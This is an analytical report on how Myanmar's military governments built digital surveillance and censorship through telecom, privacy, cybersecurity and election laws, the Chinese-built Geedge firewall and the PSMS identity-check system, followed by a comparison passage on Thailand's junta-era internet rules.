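The government of former generals that ran Myanmar before the 2015 election enacted the Telecommunications Law in October 2013. The law opened the mobile market to foreign companies and contains two clauses that later governments used heavily. Section 66(d) makes it a crime to extort, defame, disturb or threaten someone over a telecom network. The maximum sentence was three years until parliament cut it to two in 2017. Section 77 lets the communications ministry, in an emergency, order operators to suspend a service, intercept messages or hand over information. Lincoln Legal Services' *Newsletter 204* (2025), a bulletin from a Yangon law firm, takes this to mean the ministry needs no court order.

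Prosecutions under section 66(d) rose sharply after Aung San Suu Kyi's party took office in 2016, and her civilian government used section 77 to order shutdowns in Rakhine and Chin states.

In March 2017 parliament passed the Law Protecting the Privacy and Security of Citizens. Section 5 required two witnesses when officials entered a home, and section 7 required a court's permission to detain anyone for more than 24 hours, unless another law allowed it. Under section 8, officials needed a warrant or similar authorisation to search a home, watch someone, intercept a call or obtain customer records from a telecom operator. The president or the cabinet could also give permission, so the executive could approve its own searches and surveillance.

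Section 8 also forbade damaging a person's reputation, and people soon used that clause against each other. The exile news outlet The Irrawaddy reports that parliament amended the law before the coup, after more than 900 lawsuits, many for defamation. The elected government had also begun drafting a cybersecurity law that already raised concerns about digital rights, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar’s cyber law a serious threat to privacy, speech, and security*.

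### Three days in February 2021

On 13 February 2021, twelve days after the coup, Min Aung Hlaing suspended sections 5, 7 and 8 of the privacy law. His statement gave no time limit, according to Reuters' *Myanmar junta suspends laws limiting detention searches* (2021), but the amending law suspended the sections for as long as the State Administration Council existed.

Suspending sections 5 and 7 gave the army only limited new power. Lincoln Legal Services points out that the code of criminal procedure still requires two witnesses for a search and a court order to hold someone beyond 24 hours. The code had also always let police search for a suspect or for evidence without a warrant. Soldiers have often ignored the code as well. Section 8 mattered more for surveillance because it barred officials from tapping phones or demanding customer records without authority. In terrorism cases, the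 counter-terrorism rules require a government committee to approve an interception. In other cases, the main remaining limit was section 77, which leaves the decision to the ministry.

On 14 February the junta added section 505A to the Penal Code. It carries up to three years in prison for causing fear among the public, spreading false news, or inciting crimes against government employees. A prosecutor who relies on the fear clause does not have to show that a statement was false. The junta widened section 505(a), an old offence of inciting mutiny, to cover statements that damage the motivation or discipline of soldiers and civil servants. It also changed criminal procedure so that police could arrest people under section 505A without a warrant and suspects had no right to bail.

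The next day the junta amended the Electronic Transactions Law of 2004. MLex's *Personal data breaches criminalized by Myanmar military junta* lists new offences of hacking, failing to manage personal data, and sharing or modifying it in various ways. The amendment also made creating false news online to cause panic, distrust or social division punishable by one to three years in prison. It is the closest thing Myanmar has to a data protection law, but it largely exempted officials who handle data for security or criminal investigations.

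Much of that amendment came from a draft cybersecurity law that the junta had sent to telecom companies the week before. The junta put the draft aside after companies and rights groups objected, but parts of it became law by other routes, as the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins warned its clients in *Myanmar amends legislation on the privacy and security of citizens*. An elected parliament might have passed some of these clauses in time, since civilians had started the draft, but it seems much less likely to have passed section 505A and the suspension of section 8 in two days.

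### The Cybersecurity Law, draft and final text

The junta revised the draft in 2022 and then left it for almost three years. Min Aung Hlaing signed the final version, the State Administration Council's *Cybersecurity Law* (2025), on 1 January 2025. The SAC brought it into force on 30 July, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Myanmar Cybersecurity Law in force 30 July 2025* (2025) records, one day before the emergency ended. Human Rights Myanmar compared the 2022 draft with the final text, and the main differences are these:

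| Subject | 2022 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Using a VPN without permission | Up to three years in prison | No offence |
| Providing VPN services without permission | Up to one year | One to six months, a fine, or both |
| Spreading false news to cause panic | Offence | Dropped, though the Electronic Transactions Law still covers it |
| Sharing sexually explicit content | Offence | Replaced by a wider offence of distributing material "not suitable" for the public, with up to six months |
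| Location of platforms' data | Servers that the government designates | Dropped, though the government can still set storage rules |
| Personal data safeguards | Definitions, duties and penalties | Left to the Electronic Transactions Law |
| Failing to protect critical systems | Up to three years | Up to six months |
| Cryptocurrency | Offence | Dropped |

Most of these changes reduced the number of crimes or the length of sentences. The rights group still considers the final law a serious threat, mainly because of the duties it imposes on companies. A platform with 100,000 or more users in Myanmar must set up a locally registered company and obtain a registration lasting three to ten years. Operating without that registration brings a fine of at least 100 million kyat, about 48,000 dollars. Platforms of any size must be able to identify hateful material, "false news or rumors", content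 unsuitable for the public and incitement to terrorism, and remove it once they learn of it or the responsible department notifies them.

Under section 33, platforms must store each user's personal details and usage records for three years, about six times as long as Egyptian internet providers must keep their logs. The department can add other kinds of data without a new law. Section 34 requires platforms to hand over these records when a person or organisation "authorised under any law in force" asks in writing.

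Human Rights Myanmar says the cybersecurity law requires data to be handed over at the mere request of any military-controlled authority. The clause is slightly narrower, since some law must empower the person asking. But the junta had suspended section 8 of the privacy law, which required officials to have a warrant or high-level permission before demanding telecom records. The cybersecurity law itself does not require a judge to see the request.

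A platform that fails in these duties faces a warning, a fine, suspension, or deregistration and blacklisting. It can appeal to the ministry within 30 days and then, within 60 days, to a Cybersecurity Central Committee chaired by a vice-president and made up mostly of ministers. The committee's decision is final, so its appeal never reaches a court. Criminal charges under the law do go to court, but if the parties dispute a piece of electronic evidence, a national digital laboratory examines it and gives a final opinion.

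The authorities will find it hard to enforce the duties on foreign platforms. Myanmar has blocked Facebook since the week of the coup, so Meta has little to gain by setting up a company in Yangon and much to lose by storing records for the army. Facebook is still widely used. Local media outlets shared more than 270,000 items there in 2025, according to research by Data for Myanmar cited in Burma News International's *Right to information and social media freedom still strictly restricted*. The registration and retention rules burden domestic services most, because the authorities can reach their staff and offices.

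### Who the VPN rule punishes

Section 70 of the final Cybersecurity Law sets a penalty of one to six months in prison and fines starting at one million kyat for anyone who sets up a VPN or provides VPN services without the ministry's permission. The law contains no offence of using a VPN, although many news reports state that it jails people for doing so. Burma News International's *Expert Warn Public to Be Cautious as Cybersecurity Law May Be Used*, for example, lists the section 70 penalties as applying to users.

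The mistake probably began with the 2022 draft, which did punish users. When state media announced the law in January 2025, the full text was not yet available. The Diplomat noted that the announcement mentioned neither penalties for users nor the duties to remove content and hand over data. The full text showed that the junta had dropped the penalties for users but kept both duties.

Human Rights Myanmar suggests two reasons for the change. Businesses that rely on VPNs for security may have complained, or the junta's new filtering equipment may have worked well enough to make the offence unnecessary. Both explanations are plausible, but the junta has not explained its choice.

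Two provisions of the law could still put VPN users at risk. Section 44 requires permission to "establish" a VPN as well as to sell access to one, which could cover a company or even an individual running a private server. Section 73 punishes breaches of any order or directive issued under the law with up to three months in prison, and the ministry might try to use it to ban VPN use by directive. However, unlicensed VPN provision is not among the offences for which section 84 lets police arrest without a warrant.

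In August 2025, soldiers and police on patrol in Mandalay and other cities began stopping people to search their phones for VPN apps and social media, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Recent Developments on Myanmar’s Cybersecurity and Citizens Privacy Law* (2025). The council attributes the searches to the Cybersecurity Law's VPN provisions, but those provisions do not authorise street searches. Residents also complained that officers falsely accused people of hiding VPNs.

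A source in The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar junta launches street phone checks as cybersecurity law takes effect* says officers detained a woman after PSMS, the junta's system for checking people against wanted lists, flagged her guest registration. The source had heard that she faced a charge under the Counter-Terrorism Law. If a patrol stops a VPN user, what officers find on the phone and older, harsher laws may pose a greater risk than the cybersecurity law.

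### Monitoring committees and the election law

On 15 December 2023 the SAC issued Order 246/2023, which set up a committee to monitor social media without the need for a new statute. Its members came from several ministries, including home affairs, communications and information. The committee was to monitor the internet around the clock for fake news, pornography, content at odds with traditional culture, and political criticism. It was also to bring cases under existing laws and work with other organisations to disable the phone numbers and temporarily freeze the bank accounts of the accused.

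In *Crackdown on Freedom of Expression with 24-hour Monitoring*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected that the committee can impose these measures without a court order. ARTICLE 19 normally advises companies to ask for the legal basis of such demands and challenge them in court, but it judged that futile in Myanmar and urged companies to refuse outright, while taking their staff's safety into account.

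Governments have since formed similar committees at least twice. The Star's *Myanmar forms committee to take legal action against fake news* reports that the NDSC created one in November 2025 with almost the same list of targets. In July 2026 the Thai news site Prachatai (2026) reported another 24-hour committee, this time under Min Aung Hlaing's presidency. The repetition may be mostly administrative, because the NDSC dissolved 194 SAC committees when it took over in August 2025 and a new government appoints its own officials.

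Counts of people arrested for online speech vary widely. The Myanmar Internet Project, a digital rights group, counted 374 people in official announcements from February 2022 to July 2024, 114 of them women, according to Burma News International's *Over 100 women arrested under Myanmar military junta's digital repression ecosystem*. The free-expression group Athan counted about 1,650 arrests in 2025 alone. In June 2026 the home affairs ministry gave a total for the previous three years, but reports of it differ. The English edition of the Myanmar Internet Project's *Myanmar Digital Coup Quarterly* (2026) gives it as over 20,000 people charged with inciting terrorism. Burma News International's article about the same quarterly, *Digital Repression Persists Across Junta and Resistance-Controlled Areas in Myanmar, Report Finds* (2026), gives it as more than 2,000 people charged over online activity.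 One of the two figures is probably a translation error, and the lower one fits the other counts better.

In late July 2025, during the SAC's last week, the junta enacted a law to protect the coming election from "obstruction, disruption, and destruction". Speaking, organising, protesting or handing out leaflets to damage any part of the electoral process carried three to seven years in prison for an individual and five to ten for a group, much longer than the six months for unsuitable material under the cybersecurity law.

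By January 2026 the authorities had taken about 240 actions under the election law and prosecuted more than 330 people, according to junta newspapers cited by Burma News International. They also pursued Facebook users for posting, sharing or merely reacting to content opposing the vote. The figures do not separate online speech from street protests or armed attacks on polling. A state at war has good reason to prosecute such attacks, but the law treats criticism of the election and violence against it as variants of one offence. The rights group Fortify Rights called the law a "tool of repression", according to Burma News International's *Myanmar junta arrests over 200 people under election protection law*.

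### The privacy law after the vote

Myanmar voted in three phases between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, but 67 of its 330 townships held no election. The army-aligned Union Solidarity and Development Party won overwhelmingly. Parliament convened in the spring and made Min Aung Hlaing president.

This handover threatened to end the suspension of the privacy law. The suspension had already lapsed once, when the SAC dissolved, and the NDSC renewed it the next day, 1 August 2025, in the first law it passed. Because the renewal would lapse once parliament sat, the NDSC amended the privacy law itself on 3 February 2026. Lincoln Legal Services' *Newsletter 215* (2026) translates the new wording.

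Under the amended section 5, officials can enter a home without witnesses when this is "critically necessary" for national defence, security, or public peace and tranquility. The exception in section 8 has no necessity test. Officials who act lawfully and according to their duties for the same purposes no longer need a warrant or the president's permission to intercept a call or obtain phone records. The NDSC left section 7, on detention, unchanged.

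Just before the coup, an officer who wanted someone's call records needed a warrant, another legal authorisation, or permission from the president or the cabinet. Now the officer can lawfully obtain them by citing public peace, without prior approval from anyone outside the security services. This change took effect just as the formal emergency powers ended. In 2017, the elected parliament had let the president and the cabinet permit access without a warrant, and the generals extended that power to ordinary officials.

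The NDSC passed many more laws before parliament sat. It signed its third of the year on 3 February and its nineteenth, the Passport Law, on 17 March. Burma News International's *Myanmar junta enacts new passport law to tighten control over overseas travel* (2026) describes the law's broad powers to refuse and revoke passports, which rights groups expect the government to use against opponents abroad. Applicants must provide their number in a national identity system that holds biometric data.

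A new Anti-Money Laundering Law, also from March, lets the home affairs ministry access networks and intercept or cut communications, according to the Myanmar Internet Project. Police in other countries can also tap phones when investigating money laundering, usually with a judge's approval. In Myanmar, the ministry that runs the police holds this power, and the authorities already use financial rules against people accused of funding the resistance.

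### Phone registration and the new parliament

The government has presented its phone registration rules as tax collection. It said that from 1 April 2026 it would block the IMEI numbers of handsets on which no one had paid import tax, disabling them. It later gave owners of cloned handsets three more years. In June many residents of Dawei, in the south, found their phones no longer worked. International air passengers now have 30 days after arriving to register a handset.

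Turkey and Pakistan also block untaxed phones, so the policy is not unique to military rule. But in April the authorities began linking IMEI numbers to SIM registrations, which makes it much harder to avoid identification by changing SIM cards. The Myanmar Internet Project cites news reports that police were already making arrests by tracing IMEI numbers. It also cites leaked records in which the junta asked operators for customers' locations, call logs and profiles. The privacy law offered no protection against such requests when the government introduced the blocking by announcement.

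In July 2026 parliament approved its own surveillance law, the Anti-Online Scam Law, under which leaders of scam syndicates can face life imprisonment or death, according to the South China Morning Post's *Myanmar approves death sentence in crackdown on scam centres* (2026). Section 17 requires telecom operators to store subscribers' locations and call records for the state, and section 21(a) requires banks to freeze transactions at once when the government asks.

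Scam centres do great harm, and investigators would need call records to break them up. The Myanmar Internet Project fears that the authorities will also use these powers to track people and payments unconnected with fraud. It notes that they had already frozen hundreds of bank accounts in the name of fighting scams and money laundering. Parliament has made little difference to this law, which is unsurprising because the army's allies hold most of the seats.

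Prosecutors still rely mainly on older offences. When the Myanmar Internet Project names the law used in a speech case from February to July 2026, it cites section 66(d) or section 505 of the Penal Code, never the Cybersecurity Law. In February a military court sentenced Zaw Bone Hein, a supporter of the junta, to two more years under section 66(d), the maximum. In April the authorities charged U Tin Nyunt, a prize-winning author, under section 505(a) over published criticism of the military. A vendor had been arrested for selling on TikTok his book *The Generals Lied to Me*, which he wrote before the coup.

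In July police opened a case under section 66(d), which Myanmar's civilian politicians had left in force, to find out who ran the account "Paoh News-2". The account had accused the police chief of Shan State of taking bribes. The case also shows the limit of the new rules, since the police still had to investigate to identify the person running the account.

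## Network filtering and identity checks in Myanmar

Myanmar is a good test of whether decrees bring in surveillance equipment or only permit its use, because the dates of several installations are public. The timeline below relies mostly on Human Rights Watch, *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar, and *Electronic oppression* (2025), an investigation by the magazine Frontier Myanmar.

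| Date | Kind | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Law | Elected parliament requires a warrant or high-level permission for surveillance |
| Late 2020 | Equipment | Phone and internet companies have to install interception tools |
| 14 December 2020 | Equipment | 335 cameras start work in Naypyidaw |
| 13 February 2021 | Law | Junta suspends the 2017 requirement |
| June to November 2022 | Equipment | Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, runs a trial of its filtering gateway |
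| March 2023 | Equipment | Communications ministry drafts a contract for a gateway |
| April 2024 | Equipment | Ministry buys Geedge software licences |
| End of May 2024 | Equipment | Nationwide VPN blocking starts |
| 1 January 2025 | Law | Junta signs the Cybersecurity Law, in force from 30 July |
| March 2025 | Equipment | Police start checking travellers against the national database at highway checkpoints |

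None of these records shows a ministry waiting for a law before it bought or installed anything. The junta could legislate at will from its second day, but it needed more than three years to get a working nationwide VPN block. Nearly two of those years passed between the trial and the start of blocking, while officials drafted a contract, surveyed data centres and bought licences. A decree cannot shorten such delays by much. Of the junta's two laws in the table, only the suspension of the warrant rule clearly widened what officials could do with the equipment, and it came 16 months before the trial.

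It is impossible to tell from the dates whether an elected government would also have bought the gateway. In 2020 the internet provider Frontiir was already blocking websites on the civilian government's orders, according to Justice For Myanmar, but a national system for detecting VPNs goes much further.

### What the army inherited

The facial recognition cameras in Naypyidaw covered eight townships and were part of a $1.2 million project. Huawei told Human Rights Watch that it had supplied standard equipment, that the recognition software was not its product, and that it took no part in running the system. It did not say whether it had sold the cameras without that software or had left other firms to add it.

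The elected government planned similar systems for Mandalay and Yangon, and the junta continued them. Fulcrum's *Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism*, an analysis by Su Mon Thazin Aung of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, names Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua as the suppliers. Yangon alone had about 3,000 cameras before 2021. She writes that the authorities have arrested protesters after matching their faces in camera footage with a database, but does not say how many.

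Phone interception followed a similar course. Human Rights Myanmar says the authorities made operators install interception tools in late 2020, while Aung San Suu Kyi's government was still in office. The Norwegian company Telenor announced in July 2021 that it would sell its Myanmar network. According to The Star's *A year after Myanmar coup, growing surveillance threatens lives* (2022), Telenor later said it was selling to avoid breaching European sanctions, after the junta kept pressing it to activate surveillance technology. The dispute was about activating the technology, which fits the idea that the coup changed how the state used its tools more than which tools it had.

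The most serious harm on record did not require advanced equipment. Leaked Telenor documents reported by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK in 2025 show that the company gave the junta the traffic data of 1,300 customers or blocked their phones. About 500 of them were at immediate risk of arrest. Justice For Myanmar links Telenor's data to the arrests of two pro-democracy activists, Phyo Zeyar Thaw and a man known as Jimmy, both of whom the junta later executed.

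The junta also blocked websites and VPNs long before it had the gateway. According to Human Rights Myanmar, it blocked Facebook on 3 February 2021, Twitter and Instagram on 5 February, and VPNs on 8 February. OONI, a project that measures censorship from inside networks, reports in *A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar* that operators increasingly blocked the numerical addresses of servers. This method was crude because many sites can share one address. For example, a block on a single Google address also affected Snapchat's site.

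Campana, which runs international links, announced a range of Twitter's addresses as its own, and some users in other countries also lost access to Twitter. Researchers concluded that the company had probably meant to cut off only its own customers.

Soldiers caught some of what the network filters missed by searching phones. At a checkpoint in Yangon around the start of 2022, they asked a group of young men for their phones and fined one for having a VPN. Such searches had largely stopped by the time the junta signed the Cybersecurity Law in January 2025. BNI's *Tanintharyi Region Checkpoints Extorting Users of VPNs* reports that they then resumed in the south, where a driver had to pay soldiers at a bridge. The law was not yet in force and does not punish people for using a VPN, so its main effect there may have been to give soldiers a pretext for demanding money.

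### How the Geedge gateway works

Geedge Networks was founded in 2018. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is widely known as the father of the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet. The company's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, provides similar filtering for foreign governments.

The gateway sits in the operators' data centres. Fibre carrying customers' traffic passes through a device that copies the traffic for inspection and keeps the line working if the inspection machines fail. Those machines examine each connection, apply the blocking rules and send a record to servers that store and analyse it. A separate private network links the sites to control centres in Yangon and Naypyidaw, where staff of the communications ministry's National Cyber Security Center can write a single rule that applies to every operator. The operators also depend on this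 equipment. When Mytel, a network part-owned by the army, had faults in April 2024, its engineers unplugged some of the links without telling anyone and lost control of their traffic management. Officials were at the company's premises the next day.

Most traffic is now encrypted, so the gateway has to identify connections largely by the features that encryption doesn't hide. A phone that opens a secure website usually sends the site's name in readable form before encryption starts. Programs also differ in how they open a connection and in the size and timing of the packets they send. Engineers can record a VPN app's traffic and turn the pattern into a signature that the gateway can detect. Geedge did this for 12 VPNs in a July 2022 demonstration, and later showed officials how to control Viber calls and the anti-censorship tool Psiphon.

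VPN developers can change the pattern, so the system also looks for suspicious behaviour. Spring Revolution Security's *The China Backed Firewall in Myanmar*, a Burmese security group's digest of the leaked material, describes how the system flags heavy encrypted traffic as a possible VPN and can apply machine learning to the outward features of a connection. Another Geedge program then searches for the addresses of the servers behind the traffic, which the gateway can block regardless of the app people use. Because companies use VPNs for ordinary business, the gateway can also exempt chosen customers, which fits a licensing system like the one in the Cybersecurity Law.

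Geedge gave the ministry a list of 55 apps to block first, including popular VPNs and the encrypted messenger Signal. According to Human Rights Myanmar, more than 300 large Facebook pages lost about 30% of their engagement in the first months. Most of their audience therefore still got through.

Geedge advertises an ability to decrypt secure traffic, but this usually requires the user's device to trust a certificate that the gateway controls. Otherwise, officials can still see which servers a subscriber contacts, when, and from which phone mast, but not the contents of encrypted messages. Spring Revolution Security also describes functions that score users by their behaviour and insert malicious code into unencrypted pages. It assumes that Myanmar has these functions because Geedge sells its products as one package, but the documents published so far do not show that anyone has used them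 there.

### What the leak can prove

The evidence on Geedge comes mostly from its own files. More than 500 GB of source code, work logs and messages became public on 11 September 2025, according to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*. The research group InterSecLab had studied more than 100,000 of the documents and identified Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a country it could not name as customers.

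For Myanmar, the files describe equipment in 26 data centres belonging to 13 providers, in seven towns and cities. Internet in Myanmar's *Inside Myanmar's Digital Walls* adds that the system could follow 81 million connections at once. That is between two and three connections for each of the country's about 33.4 million internet users, and a single phone running several apps can easily have more than that open.

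The leak provides its strongest evidence about what the software does. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026), Ablove, Walker and colleagues built the gateway from its source code and ran it to see which kinds of traffic it reads and how its blocking rules work. They also found quirks, such as the way it generates random numbers, that let outsiders recognise it on a live network.

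In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million domain names from the leaked files and tested them from five locations. About 319,000 were censored, and 94% of those were missing from the two lists that censorship researchers use most. Some of the files probably hold lists for particular customers, but a domain's presence in a file does not show that Myanmar blocks it.

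The evidence that the system was installed is good but incomplete. Network diagrams, a deployment document from July 2024 and the record of the Mytel incident support one another. Many users also noticed nationwide VPN blocking begin a month after the ministry bought its licences. But the files end in August 2024, so they don't cover what has run since. Some details also conflict. Justice For Myanmar's chronology has six operators analysing the system's logs in January 2022, five months before the first trial installation, so one of the dates may be wrong. Spring Revolution Security counts 28 regional data centres instead of 26.

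Frontiir denies having Geedge hardware, but InterSecLab and Justice For Myanmar think the denial is false. The owner of ATOM, Telenor's successor, would neither confirm nor deny using outside systems, and at least eight of the other operators did not respond to the allegations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Researchers could test Frontiir's denial by looking for the software's distinctive behavior on its network. British, Norwegian and Danish development funds, which have invested about 39 million dollars in Frontiir since 2019, could ask for an inspection.

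Outside measurements can confirm that a site is blocked without identifying the equipment used to block it. Human Rights Myanmar used 198,000 tests from January 2025 to January 2026 to check whether people could reach particular sites through particular operators. Operators can block sites without Geedge equipment, as all of them did in 2021.

The published files also do not connect the gateway to any particular arrest. Justice For Myanmar calls for a criminal investigation of Geedge for aiding crimes against humanity, but its legal argument depends on the technology helping the junta identify its victims. The equipment clearly could do that, but proving that it did would require police records or testimony from someone who worked at one of the control centres.

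Geedge promised three years of free monthly updates and technical help, after which the ministry was to buy further support, including two engineers stationed in Myanmar. If the three years began with the licences, the free support will end in April 2027. VPN developers change their software constantly, so a gateway without updates would gradually detect fewer VPNs.

### From identity database to arrest

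The Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS) is built on a population register. In 2022 the immigration ministry began copying its paper records into a computer system, which it claimed covered 52 million citizens, nearly the whole population. Fulcrum calls these biometric records, but Frontier Myanmar reports that most of the register came from old forms and that a smaller number of people, probably millions, have since had their faces, fingerprints and irises scanned. An immigration officer said that staff copying the forms often had to guess what someone had written. People who complete the scan get a ten-digit number and a QR code, which they have so far needed mainly for passports and border crossings.

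The register flags people the authorities want to arrest. Passport offices and airports have used it since at least 2023 to catch members of the Civil Disobedience Movement, the state employees and students who walked out after the coup. Flagged people are not always arrested. In April 2025, an immigration officer at the Tachileik border bridge scanned a former civil servant's card, showed him the words "Black List" on the screen and stopped him from leaving, according to BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*.

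In March 2025 police extended the checks to highways. Frontier describes a bus that stopped near Mawlamyine that May, where a policeman typed identity card details into a tablet. Checking everyone would have taken too long, so he chose young people from regions where the resistance is strong. One passenger, a medical student who had joined the walkout, got through. Later that month, a student in Shan State failed a check because the database listed her for financing terrorism three years earlier, which she had not known.

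Sources disagree about when PSMS started. Human Rights Myanmar says March 2024, while Frontier dates the highway checks to March 2025. The name may cover several tools, though the Myanmar Internet Project, in a statement published by IFEX, describes separate systems for hotel guests, air passengers and conscripts alongside PSMS. The software's origin is also unclear, as some outlets name Russia and others Huawei.

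People who do not know whether the database flags them can pay brokers to check. A teacher who had joined the walkout paid 70,000 kyat, about $16, and travelled more calmly after learning that she was not flagged. BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* cites a driver who said that a teacher in Mon State had to pay for her release after soldiers searched her phone. Bribes make the system less effective for security, but they also give the officers who run it a reason to keep stopping people.

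Use of the system has since spread from roads to homes. In a Burmese-language report from November 2026, DVB describes soldiers, police and local officials entering houses in Yangon, photographing everyone inside, and comparing identity cards and household lists with the data on their tablets. Residents said the visits become more frequent whenever the army needs new conscripts.

### What the 1,657 arrests mean

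The best-known figure for PSMS is 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025, about 22 a day. Frontier, citing Eleven Media, attributes it to police in Mandalay Region and says it included people accused of ordinary crimes and alleged deserters. According to Human Rights Myanmar, the military claimed that the system had flagged 1,657 "fugitives" by matching their images. BNI also cites the Mandalay police, but gives about 1,650 arrests for March and April alone. Fulcrum treats the number as a minimum for the whole system.

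The difference matters because Mandalay Region has only about an eighth of the country's population, so if the figure covers that region alone, the national total was probably much higher. Frontier's version is probably the safest to use because it is the most specific about who made the arrests and who was arrested. None of the versions gives how many people the police checked, or how many of those arrested the police would have caught anyway. The figure also does not separate political opponents from thieves, and the police had an obvious interest in making their new system look effective.

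ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* finds that targeted arrests and abductions, including forced recruitment, are most common in Yangon, Ayeyarwady and Mandalay, which the army controls tightly. Where the army's control is weaker, the authorities have relied more on internet shutdowns. The Myanmar Internet Project has counted up to 357 in these areas since the coup, according to BNI's *Military Junta Increasingly Uses Surveillance Technology to Suppress Controlled States and Regions*.

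### Matching faces or looking up numbers

Human Rights Myanmar says that PSMS can identify a person from a face alone. Frontier's sources said in June 2025 that officials were checking details against the database by hand, and more than a year later DVB still described officials typing in personal details. Both accounts could be partly true, because an officer can match a face without recognition software by looking up a card number and comparing the photograph on the screen with the traveller. A security specialist told Fulcrum that the arrests seemed to involve automated matches of names, numbers and faces, but the same article reports that the system is not fully integrated and that the authorities still rely heavily on informers and hand-compiled lists.

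A calculation gives another reason to doubt that face searches produced most of the arrests. In the illustrative example below, the only figure for Myanmar is the size of the list, which is Fulcrum's estimate of how many people digital enforcement mainly targets.

If cameras checked 100,000 faces a day against photographs of 50,000 wanted people, the software would make 5 billion comparisons a day. Even if it wrongly declared a match only once in a million comparisons, a demanding standard, the police would receive 5,000 false alerts a day. If the cameras also found 22 wanted people a day, about one alert in 230 would be correct.

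A stricter setting of one false match in a billion comparisons would leave only five false alerts a day, but the software would miss more wanted people, especially where the stored photograph is old or blurred. False match rates also differ from the average for some groups, because software tends to confuse people of the same sex, age and ancestry more often. Human Rights Myanmar fears that training the software mostly on men from the Bamar, the largest ethnic group, would lead to more false matches for women and minorities, but it has not been able to test this.

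If officers instead looked up the same 100,000 people by identity number, they would open only 1,000 wrong records a day, even if they mistyped one number in a hundred and every wrong number belonged to someone else. About one record in a thousand is flagged, since 50,000 of the 52 million people are on the list. The officers would therefore see about one false alert a day, and it would show another person's name.

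Face search is still useful to a government that wants to identify people who carry no card or who walk past a camera in a crowd. Police could also manage 5,000 false alerts a day if they were spread over 500 checkpoints, ten at each. But officers would clear most of those alerts by checking the person's identity card, which they already have at a checkpoint, so the face search would add little there.

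Looking up a card's number does not show whether the card is borrowed or forged. To check that, software or an officer can compare the traveller's face with the one photograph stored under that number. Software would then make 100,000 comparisons a day instead of 5 billion. Errors in the list are harder to deal with, because an accurate lookup will still lead to the arrest of someone whom an official marked wrongly. If the authorities add the photographs that officials now take in Yangon homes to the register, either kind of face check could use these more recent images.

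## Thailand: junta orders that became permanent law

Thailand offers the longest record for testing whether a junta's digital rules outlast it. The military took power in September 2006 and again in May 2014, and elected governments followed both times. The 2014 junta, the NCPO, dissolved in July 2019. Thailand has held two general elections since then, so its politicians have had plenty of time to undo the junta's rules.

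### One Computer Crimes Act, two coups

*Mass Surveillance and the Militarization of Cyberspace in Post-Coup Thailand* (Laungaramsri, 2016) traces the Computer Crimes Act of 2007 to a 2002 draft under the elected prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra. Officials revised the draft several times before the army overthrew him, and an assembly appointed by the generals passed the final version. The legal scholar Sawatree Suksri, whom Laungaramsri cites, found that the last revision removed clauses protecting human rights and defined illegal content very broadly. So the law probably lost some safeguards because of the coup, although the idea came from a civilian government.

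The elected governments that followed used the act far more than the junta had. Court orders blocked two web addresses in 2007 and over 74,000 in 2012. The act was in force for only part of 2007, and many more Thais were online by 2012, but the increase is still very large. The prime minister in 2012 was Thaksin's sister, Yingluck Shinawatra, whose government the army overthrew two years later.

The NCPO's assembly voted unanimously to widen the act on 16 December 2016, although more than 300,000 people had signed a petition against the changes. Human Rights Watch explained at the time that the new wording let prosecutors charge people over data that was "distorted" or only partly false. Officials could already get traffic data without a court order when investigating computer crimes, and could now do so for any offence committed with a computer. They could also make providers keep user data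 for up to two years instead of one. A nine-member committee appointed by the ministry could approve requests for a court to block legal content that the committee judged contrary to public order or good morals.

Some of the amendments helped defendants. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018*, they gave immunity to companies that only carry traffic, and judges soon dismissed two cases because of the new wording. A court still had to approve each block, which the junta's own orders had not required.

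### Rule by announcement

The NCPO had already been controlling the internet for two and a half years before those amendments. On the day of the coup, it issued Announcement 12, which asked social media operators to keep out content that might incite unrest or that criticised the junta, and threatened to close those that did not. Announcement 17 ordered internet providers to monitor and suppress "distorted" news, and the NCPO called them to a meeting at the telecom regulator the next day. Announcement 26 set up a task force under the communications ministry to monitor traffic and block sites. iLaw's *Why should the NCPO Announcements/Orders be rescinded?* points out that the act required a court warrant to read encrypted data, while Announcement 26 let the task force decrypt it directly. Because blocking was left to providers, no court kept a record of who had blocked what.

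On 28 May 2014 Facebook went down across Thailand for about an hour and a half. According to Laungaramsri, up to 30 million accounts lost access and the NCPO denied responsibility. Telenor, which controlled the Thai operator DTAC, said the following month that the regulator had told DTAC to restrict access to Facebook on the afternoon of the outage.

The junta's Announcement 97 of July 2014 banned criticism of the NCPO in all media. Professional associations protested, and three days later the NCPO narrowed the ban to criticism made in bad faith and based on false information. In 2016 General Prayuth used section 44 to make the regulator responsible for punishing broadcasters who broke these rules, and to protect its officials from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. The regulator took action against one critical channel, VoiceTV, 14 times under the NCPO.

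iLaw counted more than 1,300 people whom the NCPO had summoned to report. Some of them then spent up to seven days in an army camp for what officers called "attitude adjustment". Soldiers often demanded the passwords to people's Facebook and email accounts during these sessions. With a password, they could read years of private messages without a warrant, a request to the company or interception equipment. The academic Laungaramsri was summoned to a barracks in Chiang Mai in May 2016 after a small protest. An officer told her that standing at the city gate might have been acceptable, but that posting a photo of it on Facebook with a caption about freedom was a political act.

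Military courts tried 2,177 civilians in 1,716 cases up to the end of November 2016. Weapons charges accounted for 1,577 cases. The other 139, or about 8%, concerned insults to the monarchy, sedition or breaches of the junta's orders. Military courts gave up to ten years for each count of insulting the monarchy, while civilian courts had usually given five.

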